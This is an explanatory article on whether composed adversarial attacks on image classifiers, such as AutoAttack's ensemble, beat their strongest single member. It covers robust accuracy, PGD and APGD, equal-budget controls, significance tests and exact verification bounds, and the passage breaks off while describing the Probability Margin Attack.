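# Do composed adversarial attacks outperform their strongest single component?

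## What robust accuracy measures and how attacks are combined

An adversarial attack makes a small change to an input, usually an image, so that a classifier mislabels it. Researchers often combine several attacks because one may find errors that another misses. On classifiers trained to resist attack, the combination usually lowers measured accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point more than its strongest member does alone. Larger gains occur mainly on weak defenses, which stop some attacks but not others, and in combinations that allow kinds of change no single member could make.

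### Threat models and robust accuracy

An image classifier computes one score, or logit, for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. Its input is a long list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour value of each pixel. An attacker starts from an image x whose correct class is y and looks for a second image z that lies close to x but gets a different label. The threat model fixes what "close" means: it is the set of changes an attacker may make. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define it as all valid images z with

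d(x, z) ≤ ε

where d is a distance and ε is the attacker's budget. Under the ℓ∞ distance only the largest change to any one value matters. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, so an attacker may move every colour value of every pixel by up to eight steps on the familiar scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change. With the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 an attacker can alter a few pixels heavily, provided that the rest hardly move.

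Adversarial training is the defense behind most of the models that matter here. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters θ to make its average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as the classifier's scores get worse. Adversarial training puts an attack inside that procedure. In the notation of Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026), in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, it solves

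min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max L(z, y; θ) subject to d(x, z) ≤ ε ]

For each training image, an attack approximates the inner maximum by searching for the most damaging allowed change, and the training step then adjusts θ to classify the altered image correctly. In 2020 Croce and Hein counted this method among the few that nobody had yet defeated, but its protection is partial. A well-known CIFAR-10 model that Madry and colleagues trained this way in 2018 correctly classifies 87.14% of unaltered test images but fewer than 45% under strong attack.

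The second of those figures is a robust accuracy. Ideally it would be the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change, but nobody can check every change because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and at ε = 8/255 most of them can take 17 different settings. Researchers instead run an attack on each image and measure the share that the classifier still labels correctly. Images that it got wrong before the attack also count as errors. Differences between robust accuracies are in percentage points, or points.

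The robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If the attack finds an allowed z that the classifier gets wrong, that image is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by feeding z to the classifier. If it finds nothing, the search may have missed a z that works. The images that survive an attack therefore include all the truly robust ones plus an unknown number that a better search would have broken. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that nobody can tell from a high figure alone whether the defense is strong or the attack is weak. The overestimates have been large in practice. When Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published models, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded 10 points in 13 cases.

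For a few models, a lower bound on robust accuracy is also known. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits so that it is possible to prove, for individual images, that no change within the budget can alter the predicted label. Croce and Hein cite a verified robust accuracy of 93.32% for this model. Its robust accuracy is 93.97% under the strongest of their four attacks and 93.96% under all four combined, so no combination of attacks could lower the best single result by more than 0.65 points. For photographs with large budgets, provable defenses were at that time well behind adversarial training, so for most models in the literature it is unknown how far robust accuracy could fall below the best single attack's result.

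### Projected gradient descent and the four members of AutoAttack

Most of the attacks in question are refinements of projected gradient descent, or PGD. It assumes a white-box attacker, one with full access to the model, who can compute how the loss responds to each colour value. Under the ℓ∞ distance a single step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + η · sign ∇L(xₖ, y) )

The gradient ∇L gives, for each value in the image, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign keeps only that direction, and η is the step size. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest allowed image, which under ℓ∞ means clipping each value to its allowed range. For example, if a colour value starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and may range from 92 to 108, a step that takes it to 111 is clipped to 108. The attack repeats the step many times. A restart runs the same attack again from a new starting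 point, usually chosen at random from the allowed set.

Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to two causes, one of which is the fixed step size. Their alternative, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a large step of 2ε and checks progress at set points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled without a recent cut in step size, APGD halves the step and resumes from the best image so far. With the same loss, the best fixed-step version of PGD reduced average robust accuracy over 43 models to 50.47%, and APGD reduced it to 48.53%. Some of those models are weak defenses, so the 1.94-point difference does not carry over directly to strong ones, but tuning a single attack better can lower robust accuracy as much as adding another attack to it.

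The other cause is the loss. PGD normally maximises cross-entropy, which is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose the correct class has a score of 10, the next three classes 8, 3 and 1, and the rest less. Then p is about 0.88 and the gradient is informative. Multiply all the scores by 100 and the classifier's decisions stay exactly the same, but p is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD stands still. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. In the version that aims at a chosen wrong class t, it is

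−( z(y) − z(t) ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

where z(y) and z(t) are the scores of the correct class and the target, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third and fourth highest scores. With the numbers above and the runner-up as target it comes to −2/8, or −0.25, both before and after the multiplication. Rescaled scores are one route to gradient masking, a property of a defense that makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the model robust.

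AutoAttack puts four attacks together with fixed settings, so that a user has nothing to tune:

- **APGD-CE** runs APGD once on the cross-entropy loss for 100 steps, with any wrong label as its goal.
- **APGD-T** runs APGD on the targeted DLR loss, 100 steps for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- **FAB-T** looks for the smallest change that produces an error. At each step it approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class by a flat surface and moves towards it, again for nine targets and 100 steps each. The image counts as broken if the change it finds fits within ε.
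- **Square** uses no gradients at all. It alters random square patches of the image, looks at the resulting scores and keeps a patch if it helps, for up to 5,000 tries. Gradient masking does not stop it.

*Less is More* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) gives ten targets for APGD-T where the original paper has nine. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes for any image.

A common unit of computation for attacks is the query, one forward or one backward pass through the model. APGD needs one of each per step, so on an image it fails to break, APGD-CE uses about 200 queries and APGD-T about 1,800. Square uses 5,000 on such an image. *RobustBench* (2020), the main public leaderboard of robust models, ranks entries by robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its maintainers also invite outsiders to submit attacks tailored to a particular defense, especially where AutoAttack flags that it may have overestimated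 robust accuracy.

AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks, run in the order listed. As Melis and colleagues describe the pipeline, each attack receives only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. People call this sequential, but the attacks are not chained, because each one works from the original image and does not use the previous attack's altered version. Random starting points aside, a different order would change the number of queries but not the final set of broken images.

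### Ensembles, sequences and composite perturbations

In an ensemble, several attacks run separately on the same original image, and the image counts as broken if any one of them succeeds. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the classifier still labels image i correctly after attack j, and 0 if it does not. Over n images, attack j alone leaves a robust accuracy of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢⱼ, and the ensemble leaves

R = (1/n) Σᵢ minⱼ sᵢⱼ

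On any image, the minimum over all members is at most the value for any one member. Averaging over the images preserves the inequality, so an ensemble never does worse than its strongest member, the one with the lowest robust accuracy when run alone. Beating that member is therefore not a discovery in itself. An experiment can measure the size of the gain, which equals the share of images that the strongest member failed to break and some other member broke.

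Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 images correctly before any attack. Attack A breaks 480 of them, attack B breaks 470, and 465 images are broken by both, so together the attacks break 480 + 470 − 465 = 485. Robust accuracy is 52.0% under A, 53.0% under B and 51.5% under the ensemble. Although B is nearly as strong as A, adding it gains only 0.5 points, from the five images that only B breaks. It is hard to predict this gain from the two individual scores. With the same scores, it would be zero if A also broke all 470 of B's images and 47 points if A broke none of them. A much weaker attack can also add more than B does. One that breaks only 60 images, 30 of which A missed, would add 3 points.

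Real figures for the Madry model are similar to the example. Alone, APGD-CE leaves 44.75% robust accuracy, APGD-T 44.28%, FAB-T 44.75% and Square 53.10%. The ensemble leaves 44.04%. The 0.24-point difference between the ensemble and APGD-T, the strongest single attack, is 24 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Croce and Hein give two reasons for combining diverse attacks. These figures illustrate the milder one, that attacks of similar strength succeed on partly different images. The other is that on some classifiers a given attack fails badly while another still works.

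The guarantee holds only if a member attack's results alone and in the ensemble come from the same run. In Al-Najjar and Jelasity's experiments on one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy is 67.29% under APGD-T alone and 67.31% under an ensemble of APGD-T and APGD-CE, although by the formula the ensemble's figure cannot be higher. The paper does not explain this. Separate runs with different random starts would produce such a discrepancy, and if that is the reason, gains of two or three hundredths of a percentage point are too small to be meaningful.

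Attacks that search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, such as FAB, fit the same scheme. For each image, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest such change found by any attack in the ensemble, and count the images for which it exceeds ε. They can compute the ensemble's robust accuracy at any budget this way without rerunning the attacks.

An attack sequence feeds the output of one attack into the next: x₁ = A₁(x), x₂ = A₂(x₁), and so on. A₁ may move the image close to a decision boundary, so that A₂ succeeds where it would have failed from the original image. An ensemble cannot do this, because it breaks only the images that at least one member breaks by itself. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2020) search for such sequences automatically in *Composite Adversarial Attacks*.

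Chained attacks need re-projection to stay within one threat model. If A₁ moves a colour value from 100 to 108 and A₂ then treats 108 as the original value, A₂ may move it to 116, twice the permitted change. Re-projection clips or shrinks the accumulated change after each attack so that the image stays within ε of the original x, which here returns the value to 108. Without this step, a longer chain has a larger budget, so lower robust accuracy is not evidence of a better search.

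Even with re-projection, the last output alone can be weaker than a component. Suppose A₁ turns a picture of a cat into one that the classifier labels "dog". A₂ starts from that image and aims for "deer", but runs out of steps after crossing back into the region labelled "cat". An evaluation that checks only x₂ counts the image as robust, although A₁ had already broken it. Re-projection can also undo a success by pulling an image back across the decision boundary. An evaluation can avoid both problems by keeping the intermediate results and counting the image as broken if either x₁ or x₂ fools the classifier, which amounts to an ensemble over the stages of the chain.

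That only partly restores the guarantee. The chain now does at least as well as A₁, and a longer chain does at least as well as any shorter chain it begins with. But the chain can do worse than A₂ run from the original image, because A₂(x₁) and A₂(x) are different searches, and a new starting point can hurt as well as help. If A₂ is the strongest component, the chain can therefore lose to it. Ruling this out requires also running A₂ from x and pooling the results, which takes more computation. Because a chain can lose to its strongest component, a win over that component is more informative than an ensemble's win, though part of the gain may come simply from the additional steps.

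A composite perturbation mixes different kinds of change in one image, for example a rotation, a shift in hue and pixel noise, which enlarges the set of allowed images. If an attacker can rotate an image by up to 10 degrees and then add noise of at most ε to every value, the set contains every image the noise attack could produce (when the angle is zero), every rotated image (when the noise is zero), and all the images that are both rotated and noisy, which neither attack could reach alone. True robust accuracy over this larger set can only be equal or lower, so a composite attack may beat a perfect noise attack even if it searches poorly. An ensemble of a rotation attack and a noise attack falls in between, because it covers both kinds of image but none that combines the two changes. When a composite perturbation gives a lower robust accuracy than the best noise attack, the two figures come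 from different threat models, and the result is better evidence about the classifier than about the merits of combining attacks.

### What counts as a single attack

Comparing a combined attack with its "strongest single component" assumes that we can tell what counts as a single attack, which is difficult with APGD-T. Every table lists it as one attack, but it consists of nine targeted runs and breaks an image if any of them succeeds. By the definition above, it is already an ensemble, and a good part of its strength comes from that. Croce and Hein compared it with five restarts of APGD on the untargeted DLR loss, which accepts any wrong label. The targeted version gave a lower robust accuracy on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs). On the Madry model, robust accuracy was 44.28% under the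 targeted version and 46.03% under the untargeted one. The comparison is not quite even, since nine runs of 100 steps use more computation than five.

AutoAttack's gain over its strongest component depends on what counts as one attack. If APGD-T is one attack, the gain on the Madry model is 0.24 points. Splitting APGD-T and FAB-T into their targeted runs would require a score for each run, which Croce and Hein do not report. Of the remaining attacks, APGD-CE is the strongest, with a robust accuracy of 44.75%, and AutoAttack gains 0.71 points over it, about three times as much. Each named attack with its published settings usually counts as one component, including APGD-T. This convention favours the single attack because it credits APGD-T with all the benefit of its nine targets. Restarts raise the same problem, because ten restarts of one attack are an ensemble of ten runs that differ only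 in their starting points. Scionis and colleagues avoid the problem by giving restarts and targeted runs their own query budgets, separate from that of the basic attack.

Other attacks are hard to classify as single or composed because they change their loss partway through. Al-Najjar and Jelasity modify APGD so that it takes its initial gradient from cross-entropy and then optimises the DLR loss for the rest of the run. They present this as a single untargeted attack, and it needs no more computation than one. On the CIFAR-10 model mentioned above, it reduces robust accuracy to 67.67%, compared with 70.28% for APGD with cross-entropy throughout and 68.23% with DLR throughout. One could also describe it as a very short attack followed by a longer one, in which case the 0.56-point improvement over the better of the two losses would be a gain from chaining. The Probability Margin Attack of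 *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) likewise changes its objective between two stages, and it also includes several targets and random restarts.

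## How to test a claimed gain over the best single attack

If APGD-T counts as one attack, it is the baseline a composed attack has to beat. Even if the composed attack yields lower robust accuracy than APGD-T, the difference could come from images that are easier to attack, a poorly tuned baseline, extra computation or luck. An evaluator can rule these out one at a time, starting with the checks that take the least work.

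### The same task and a well-tuned baseline

Both attacks must use the same trained model, images and threat model. When robust accuracy is near 50%, it typically varies by about 1.6 points between random samples of 1,000 test images. A composed attack scored on 1,000 images may therefore differ by a point or two from a published AutoAttack figure for all 10,000, even if the two attacks are equally strong. Software versions can also affect the comparison. *RobustBench* found that changing the versions of two standard programming libraries could shift an ImageNet model's accuracy on 5,000 unaltered images by up to 0.16 points, or eight images. Running both attacks in one environment is safer than copying the baseline from another paper.

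To check that an attack stayed within the threat model, the evaluator can save the altered images, measure how far each is from its original, confirm that all colour values are between 0 and 1, and run the classifier on the saved images again. An image counts as broken only if it is within the allowed distance, has valid colour values, and is still misclassified. These checks catch chains of attacks that exceed the distance limit because they don't project the images back within it.

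The next step is to run every member alone at its own best settings. A composed attack often divides its steps among the members, so each gets only a few, and its score there understates its strength. Tuning can matter more than combining. A better step-size rule alone can improve an attack by almost two points on average, as the comparison of APGD with fixed-step PGD showed. The evaluator should choose the step size, loss and number of steps on images that are not used in the final comparison.

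The strongest attack in a combination can differ from one model to the next. Someone who must pick one attack before seeing the defense would reasonably pick the one that is strongest on average, and comparing the combination with that attack shows how well the combination protects against that attack failing on a particular model. But where that attack does fail, another member could have produced the measured gain alone. Testing whether combining attacks helps on a given model therefore requires comparing the combination with the strongest member on that model.

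### Giving one attack the whole budget

A composed attack usually uses more computation than any of its component attacks, and extra computation helps most attacks. The equal-budget control gives the strongest component as much computation as the whole composed attack, through restarts, extra target classes or longer runs. Any remaining gain must come from the variety of the attacks.

An ensemble of APGD-T and Square uses about 1,800 + 5,000 = 6,800 queries on a CIFAR-10 image that neither attack breaks. With the same number of queries, APGD-T alone could make three complete runs from different starting points, with 1,400 queries left over, or one run with about 378 steps per target class instead of 100. It could not use more target classes on CIFAR-10, because it already tries all nine wrong classes, but it could on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.

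Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe when a restart can help. PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an error, meaning the region from which its steps lead to an image that the classifier gets wrong. With a random start, the chance of success p on a given image is the share of the allowed set that lies in such basins. The chance that at least one of r independent restarts succeeds is

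1 − (1 − p)^r

If each restart of an attack has a 10% chance of breaking an image, ten independent restarts have a 65% chance. If each restart has no chance, more restarts won't help, but an attack with a different loss may succeed on its first run because its loss has different basins. The best evidence for combining attacks therefore comes from images that the strongest attack has almost no chance of breaking from any starting point, but that another attack in the combination has a good chance of breaking.

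Restarting an attack is a strong alternative to adding another one. The selection procedure of Scionis and colleagues divides a fixed query budget among new attacks, other target classes and restarts, choosing whichever has the largest expected improvement per query. In their largest ℓ∞ ensemble, restarts of three attacks take up 8,700 of the 12,000 queries. An experiment that gives a composed attack 12,000 queries and its strongest member 1,000 therefore leaves out restarts, one of the most productive ways to use the other 11,000.

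A claim that combining attacks is better than running one of them for longer needs a control in which the single attack gets the same total budget as the combination. The control can also strengthen the claim. If three more runs of APGD-T break nothing new and Square breaks ten further images, computation alone does not explain the gain. The result may depend on whether the budget is measured in queries, gradient evaluations or running time, so the evaluator should state the unit. The control is unnecessary when the claim is only that a model is less robust than people thought, because a valid altered image proves this however much computation it took to find.

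### Separating the effect of chaining

Testing an attack sequence requires one more comparison, with a plain ensemble that runs the same attacks with the same settings but starts each from the original image. Suppose the strongest attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 52.0% and the sequence leaves 51.4%. The strongest attack leaves 51.7% when given the sequence's whole budget, and the plain ensemble leaves 51.5%. Of the sequence's 0.6-point gain, extra computation would have delivered 0.3 points without a second attack. Using different attacks accounts for another 0.2 points, and chaining them accounts for the remaining 0.1.

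This calculation works only if the ensemble and the sequence have the same members and the same number of steps. Mao and colleagues report a plain ensemble beside their searched sequence, but the ensemble includes a PGD attack that the sequence lacks, so the difference between the two scores reflects both chaining and the change of members. The comparison should also count successes at intermediate steps for both attacks. If the sequence keeps its intermediate results and the ensemble keeps only the last output of each member, part of the apparent benefit of chaining comes from this difference in counting.

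### Searching on other images and other models

Many composed attacks are found by searching over hundreds of candidates, and the candidate with the best score usually owes it partly to luck. Suppose 100 candidates are equally strong and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.07 points, a realistic figure for 10,000 images. The best score will then overstate the candidate's strength by nearly 0.2 points on average. With 1,000 images, both the errors and the overstatement are about three times as large. Scoring the winner on images not used in the search removes this bias. Mao and colleagues did this, searching on 4,000 training images and scoring on the 10,000 test images.

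Searching for a composed attack on the test set gives a valid upper bound on robust accuracy for those images, because an image that the attack breaks is still broken even if the search got lucky. But a fair comparison counts the search as part of the composed attack's budget and gives the strongest single attack as many attempts.

An attack that works on fresh images may still fail on other classifiers, because the search that produced it may have exploited a weakness of the model it ran on. Scionis and colleagues built their ensembles on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. Their score measures how close an ensemble comes to the best result of the whole attack pool, and the average scores for the two groups of models differed by less than 0.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the ensembles transfer, although nine of the 13 test models come from the same paper or code library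 as one of the 17. A stricter test would hold out whole families of defenses.

### How large a gap has to be

The test images are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different robust accuracy. For a robust accuracy R on n images, the standard error, or typical size of this variation, is

√( R(1 − R) / n )

Near 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points on 10,000 images and 1.6 points on 1,000. When two attacks run on the same images, most of this variation cancels out of the difference between them, because only images that exactly one attack breaks contribute to the gap. Without this cancellation, gains of a tenth of a point would be too small to measure.

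Let b be the number of images that attack A breaks and attack B misses, and c the number for which the reverse holds. A's advantage is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

which is very close to √(b + c)/n when disagreements are rare. Suppose that on 10,000 images b is 27 and c is 20. The gap is 7 images, or 0.07 points. The standard error is √47, or about 6.9 images, which is also 0.07 points. Gaps of this size turn up easily by chance. If A and B were equally strong, each of the 47 disagreements would be like the toss of a fair coin, and 47 tosses give a split of 27 to 20 or a more uneven one almost four times in ten. With 47 disagreements, the split would have to be about 31 to 16, a gap of 0.15 points, before chance became an unlikely explanation.

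Mao and colleagues report the same 0.07-point gap as in the example, with 49.18% for their sequence and 49.25% for AutoAttack on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. They do not report how many images the two attacks disagree on. Without that number, or the outcome for every image, a reader cannot tell whether the gap is larger than chance would produce.

Nested attacks need different treatment. If A is an ensemble that includes this same run of B, c is zero and the gap cannot be negative. A gain of 7 images then means b = 7, which shows without a test that A did better on this sample. The size of the gain on other images is still uncertain. For a count of 7, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 14 images, or 0.03 to 0.14 points. A gap of 0.07 points is therefore solid evidence of a small gain when an ensemble is compared with its own member, but weak evidence when the two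 attacks are unrelated. Even for an ensemble, it is not evidence of a gain at equal budget, since the member may break the same seven images with enough restarts.

An attack's result can also vary with its random starting points. *RobustBench* reports only very small fluctuations when AutoAttack was repeated with four random seeds on each of four models. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack* (2021) tested an attack that adds a learned optimizer to PGD, running it four times on each of four CIFAR-10 defenses. Robust accuracy under this attack had a standard deviation of 0.01 points on each defense. On one of them, the runs gave 58.57%, 58.59%, 58.58% and 58.57%, compared with 58.73% for ordinary PGD. The gains over PGD were 0.13 to 0.15 points on all four defenses, so the learned attack's seed is unlikely to explain them, though the paper gives only a single figure for PGD.

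Restarts can help even when scores vary little between seeds. Suppose a test set of 10,000 images includes 100 that an attack breaks with a probability of 1% per run. Each run breaks about one of them, give or take one, so the scores vary by only 0.01 percentage points. But each run tends to break a different image, so ten runs together break between nine and ten, which lowers robust accuracy by almost 0.09 points compared with a single run. Measuring what restarts add therefore requires running them and pooling the results.

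A composed attack that beats the best single attack on 20 models out of 20 is more convincing than one that does so on a single model. But those 20 results are weaker evidence than 20 independent experiments would be, because the models are usually tested on the same images and often share architectures and training data.

### How much room any attack has left

Composed attacks may gain little because the best single attack already breaks nearly every image that can be broken, or because all the component attacks miss the same breakable images. Exact verification can distinguish these cases, but so far only on small networks.

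Tjeng and colleagues turn the search for an error into a mixed-integer program, a system of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Their networks consist of linear operations and ReLUs, units that output y = max(x, 0) for an input x. The verifier first calculates limits l and u between which x must stay for every allowed image. If u is at most zero, the unit is always off, and if l is at least zero, it is always on. For any other unit, the program adds a variable a that is 0 or 1, with the constraints

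y ≤ x − l(1 − a), y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≥ 0

Setting a = 1 forces y = x, and setting a = 0 forces y = 0, so the constraints reproduce the unit exactly. A solver then looks for an allowed image on which some wrong class scores higher than the correct one. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists. In the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of binary variables.

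The method gave a definite answer for all 10,000 test images on each of five handwritten-digit classifiers. The first network in the table was trained adversarially, and the others were trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the loss. Budgets are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Network | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
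| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 0.71 |
| Convolutional, provable training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| Convolutional, provable training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| Convolutional, provable training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| Convolutional, provable training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

Each gap is the most that any attack, composed or single, could have gained over PGD on that network. The gap is well under one point at the smallest budget and almost ten points at the largest. PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget, where the basins of attraction are probably small. The experiments predate APGD, so these gaps overstate how much a combination of modern attacks could add. Tjeng and colleagues also used a single random start when they analysed the misses. If the figures in the table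 come from equally few starts, more restarts alone might close part of the gap.

On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, PGD gave a robust accuracy of 23.48%, while the true value was known to lie between 22.40% and 22.71%. PGD thus overstated robust accuracy by about one point. But this network was also trained for provable robustness and classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly, so it doesn't represent well the models on which composed attacks are compared.

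Networks are much harder to verify after ordinary adversarial training than after provable training. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture of 4,804 ReLUs. In the provably trained network, about 121 units per image could switch between on and off, and verification took 3.5 seconds on average. In the adversarially trained network, 546 units could switch and verification took 136 seconds. Even with up to 20 minutes per image, the solver could only determine the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy to within three percentage points.

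Later verifiers are faster. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) calculates a lower bound on the correct class's lead over a rival across all allowed images. If the bound is above zero, that rival can never win. Otherwise the method picks a ReLU that could be on or off, calculates a tighter bound for each case, and repeats this until it has a proof or runs out of time. The proofs already found remain valid, so stopping early still gives a lower bound on robust accuracy.

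On six small CIFAR-10 networks with adversarial training, this lower bound was 3.5 to 18.5 points below the robust accuracy under PGD. On one network, the method verified 44.0% of images, while 50.0% survived 200 steps of PGD. The budget was 2/255, a quarter of the usual one, and the test covered 200 images, so each image counts for half a point. Nobody knows how much of each gap comes from errors that PGD missed and how much from robust images that the verifier could not verify. In the same paper, the two figures coincide at 24.8% for a small residual network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, so no combination of attacks could have improved on PGD there.

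The gap also depends on how the network was trained. *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) examines networks whose weights and activations take only two values. At a fixed test budget, the gap between PGD and exact verification narrowed as the perturbations in training grew. Training with larger perturbations raised the verified accuracy but lowered the accuracy under PGD, so ranking the networks by PGD accuracy alone would have put them in the wrong order.

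Verification can also show how close an attack comes to finding the smallest change that causes an error. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), a verification procedure started from the smallest error-causing changes found by the Carlini-Wagner attack, a well-known single attack, and shrank them further for 85.2% of the test images. The median reduction was 6% and the largest 14%. A 6% reduction affects robust accuracy only for images where the smallest change the attack found is above the budget by at most about 6%. An attack can therefore narrowly miss the smallest change on most images and still give a nearly correct robust accuracy.

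None of these studies provides a useful lower bound for a large adversarially trained classifier at 8/255. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers*, an earlier paper from 2018, obtained no informative bound even for much smaller convolutional networks with adversarial training, so it used small fully connected ones instead. For large models, the best available reference is the pooled result of every attack an evaluator can run. It can show that a particular ensemble falls short, but it is itself only an upper bound.

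### A short checklist

A claim that a composed attack beats its strongest component is credible if the paper shows that:

- both attacks ran on the same model and images, and every altered image passed a separate check of the threat model;
- the baseline is the strongest member on that model, at its own best settings;
- the gain survives when that member gets the whole budget as restarts, extra targets or longer runs;
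- a sequence also beats a plain ensemble of the same members;
- the search used neither the images nor the models of the final test;
- for attacks that are not nested, the gap is at least twice √(b + c)/n, and it holds across several random seeds.

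## How close one strong attack comes to a fixed ensemble

AutoAttack is the easiest combination to compare with its component attacks, because Croce and Hein ran all four on the same models and images and published each one's robust accuracy next to the ensemble's. The ensemble pools those same runs, so even a one-image gap is a real gain on that test set.

### AutoAttack and its members

Their main table covers 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255. On sixteen of them, AutoAttack's robust accuracy was less than six points below the original paper's figure, so the original evaluation was roughly right. APGD-T was the strongest member on all sixteen, and the ensemble gained between 0 and 0.30 points over it, with a median of 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. The Madry model's gap of 0.24 points is therefore among the largest in this group. On the other nine models, most of which are weak defenses,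 the original papers overstated robust accuracy by more than 11 points, and the ensemble gained up to 2.17 points over its best member.

The gains were just as small in other settings. AutoAttack beat APGD-T by 0.06 and 0.03 points on two CIFAR-100 models, and by one image out of 1,000 on an ImageNet model. It gained nothing on any of the six models that Croce and Hein tested under the ℓ2 distance. On handwritten digits, the strongest member was Square, and the ensemble beat it by less than 0.2 points. Using only APGD-T would have overstated robust accuracy by 0.8 to 5.6 points on eight of the nine digit classifiers. An ensemble thus protects an evaluator who does not know in advance which attack will be strongest, even when it adds almost nothing to that attack.

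Other researchers got the same result for photographs. In *Imbalanced Gradients*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran APGD-T alone and AutoAttack on 17 CIFAR-10 defenses. They diagnosed a gradient problem in six. On the other eleven, robust accuracy under APGD-T was between 0.03 points lower and 0.07 points higher than under AutoAttack. The two figures apparently come from separate runs, so differences of about 0.03 points are probably noise.

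Melis and colleagues repeated this test in 2025 on newer models. They switched on AutoAttack's component attacks one after another and recorded the share of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on which the attack succeeded. Three of their four models do not rely on gradient masking. Two of these are convolutional networks whose adversarial training included generated images, and the third, XCiT-L12, is a vision transformer. The table gives the success rates under the ℓ∞ distance.

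| Model | APGD-CE | + APGD-T | + FAB-T | + Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| XCiT-L12 | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |

These rates seem to include images that the model misclassified before any attack, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the rate. That gives 67.8% for the first model, close to its 67.31% under AutoAttack on all 10,000 test images.

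After APGD-T had run, FAB-T and Square together broke one more image on one model and none on the others. Melis and colleagues also varied the setup by turning random starting points on or off, and by turning on or off the averaging of gradients over several transformed copies of the image. In all 24 combinations of model, distance and setup, FAB-T and Square never added more than two images. They recommend running only APGD-CE and APGD-T on standard robust models and keeping the full ensemble for defenses suspected of gradient masking, where Square helped.

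The table shows cumulative ensembles, so the jump of 1.5 to 3.6 points in its second column does not measure the benefit of combining the two attacks. Melis and colleagues cite the jump as a reason to pair an attack with its targeted version, but they do not report a result for APGD-T alone. On Croce and Hein's sixteen models, APGD-T alone beat APGD-CE by 0.5 to 8.4 points, so the jump may come almost entirely from replacing a weaker attack with a stronger one. Al-Najjar and Jelasity compared APGD-T alone with the pair on one CIFAR-10 model, and adding APGD-CE brought no improvement.

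A sample of 1,000 images is also too small to detect the gains in question. An added attack that could break a further 0.3% of all images would still have about a 5% chance of breaking none of the 1,000 tested. The ablation therefore rules out large contributions from FAB-T and Square on these three models, but the tests on 10,000 images give better evidence of how small the contributions are.

### A stronger single attack

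APGD-T needs nine targeted runs to come this close to AutoAttack. The Probability Margin Attack, or PMA, from *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, aims to do it with one untargeted run of 100 steps. It maximises the loss

p_max − p_y

where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class and p_max is the highest probability it gives to any wrong class. The loss is negative while the classifier is right and becomes positive when a wrong class takes the lead. For the earlier example with scores of 10, 8, 3 and 1, p_y is about 0.88 and p_max about 0.12, so the loss is −0.76.

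The gradient of any probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. Applying this to both terms gives

∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The first part is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, which pushes the image away from the correct class without targeting a particular wrong one. The second is the gradient of a targeted cross-entropy, which pushes the image towards the leading wrong class. In the example, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so PMA starts out much like APGD-CE. As the image approaches the decision boundary, p_y and p_max move towards equality, and so do the weights. When the weights are equal, the sum points in the same direction as the gradient of z_max − z_y, the difference between the two classes' scores.

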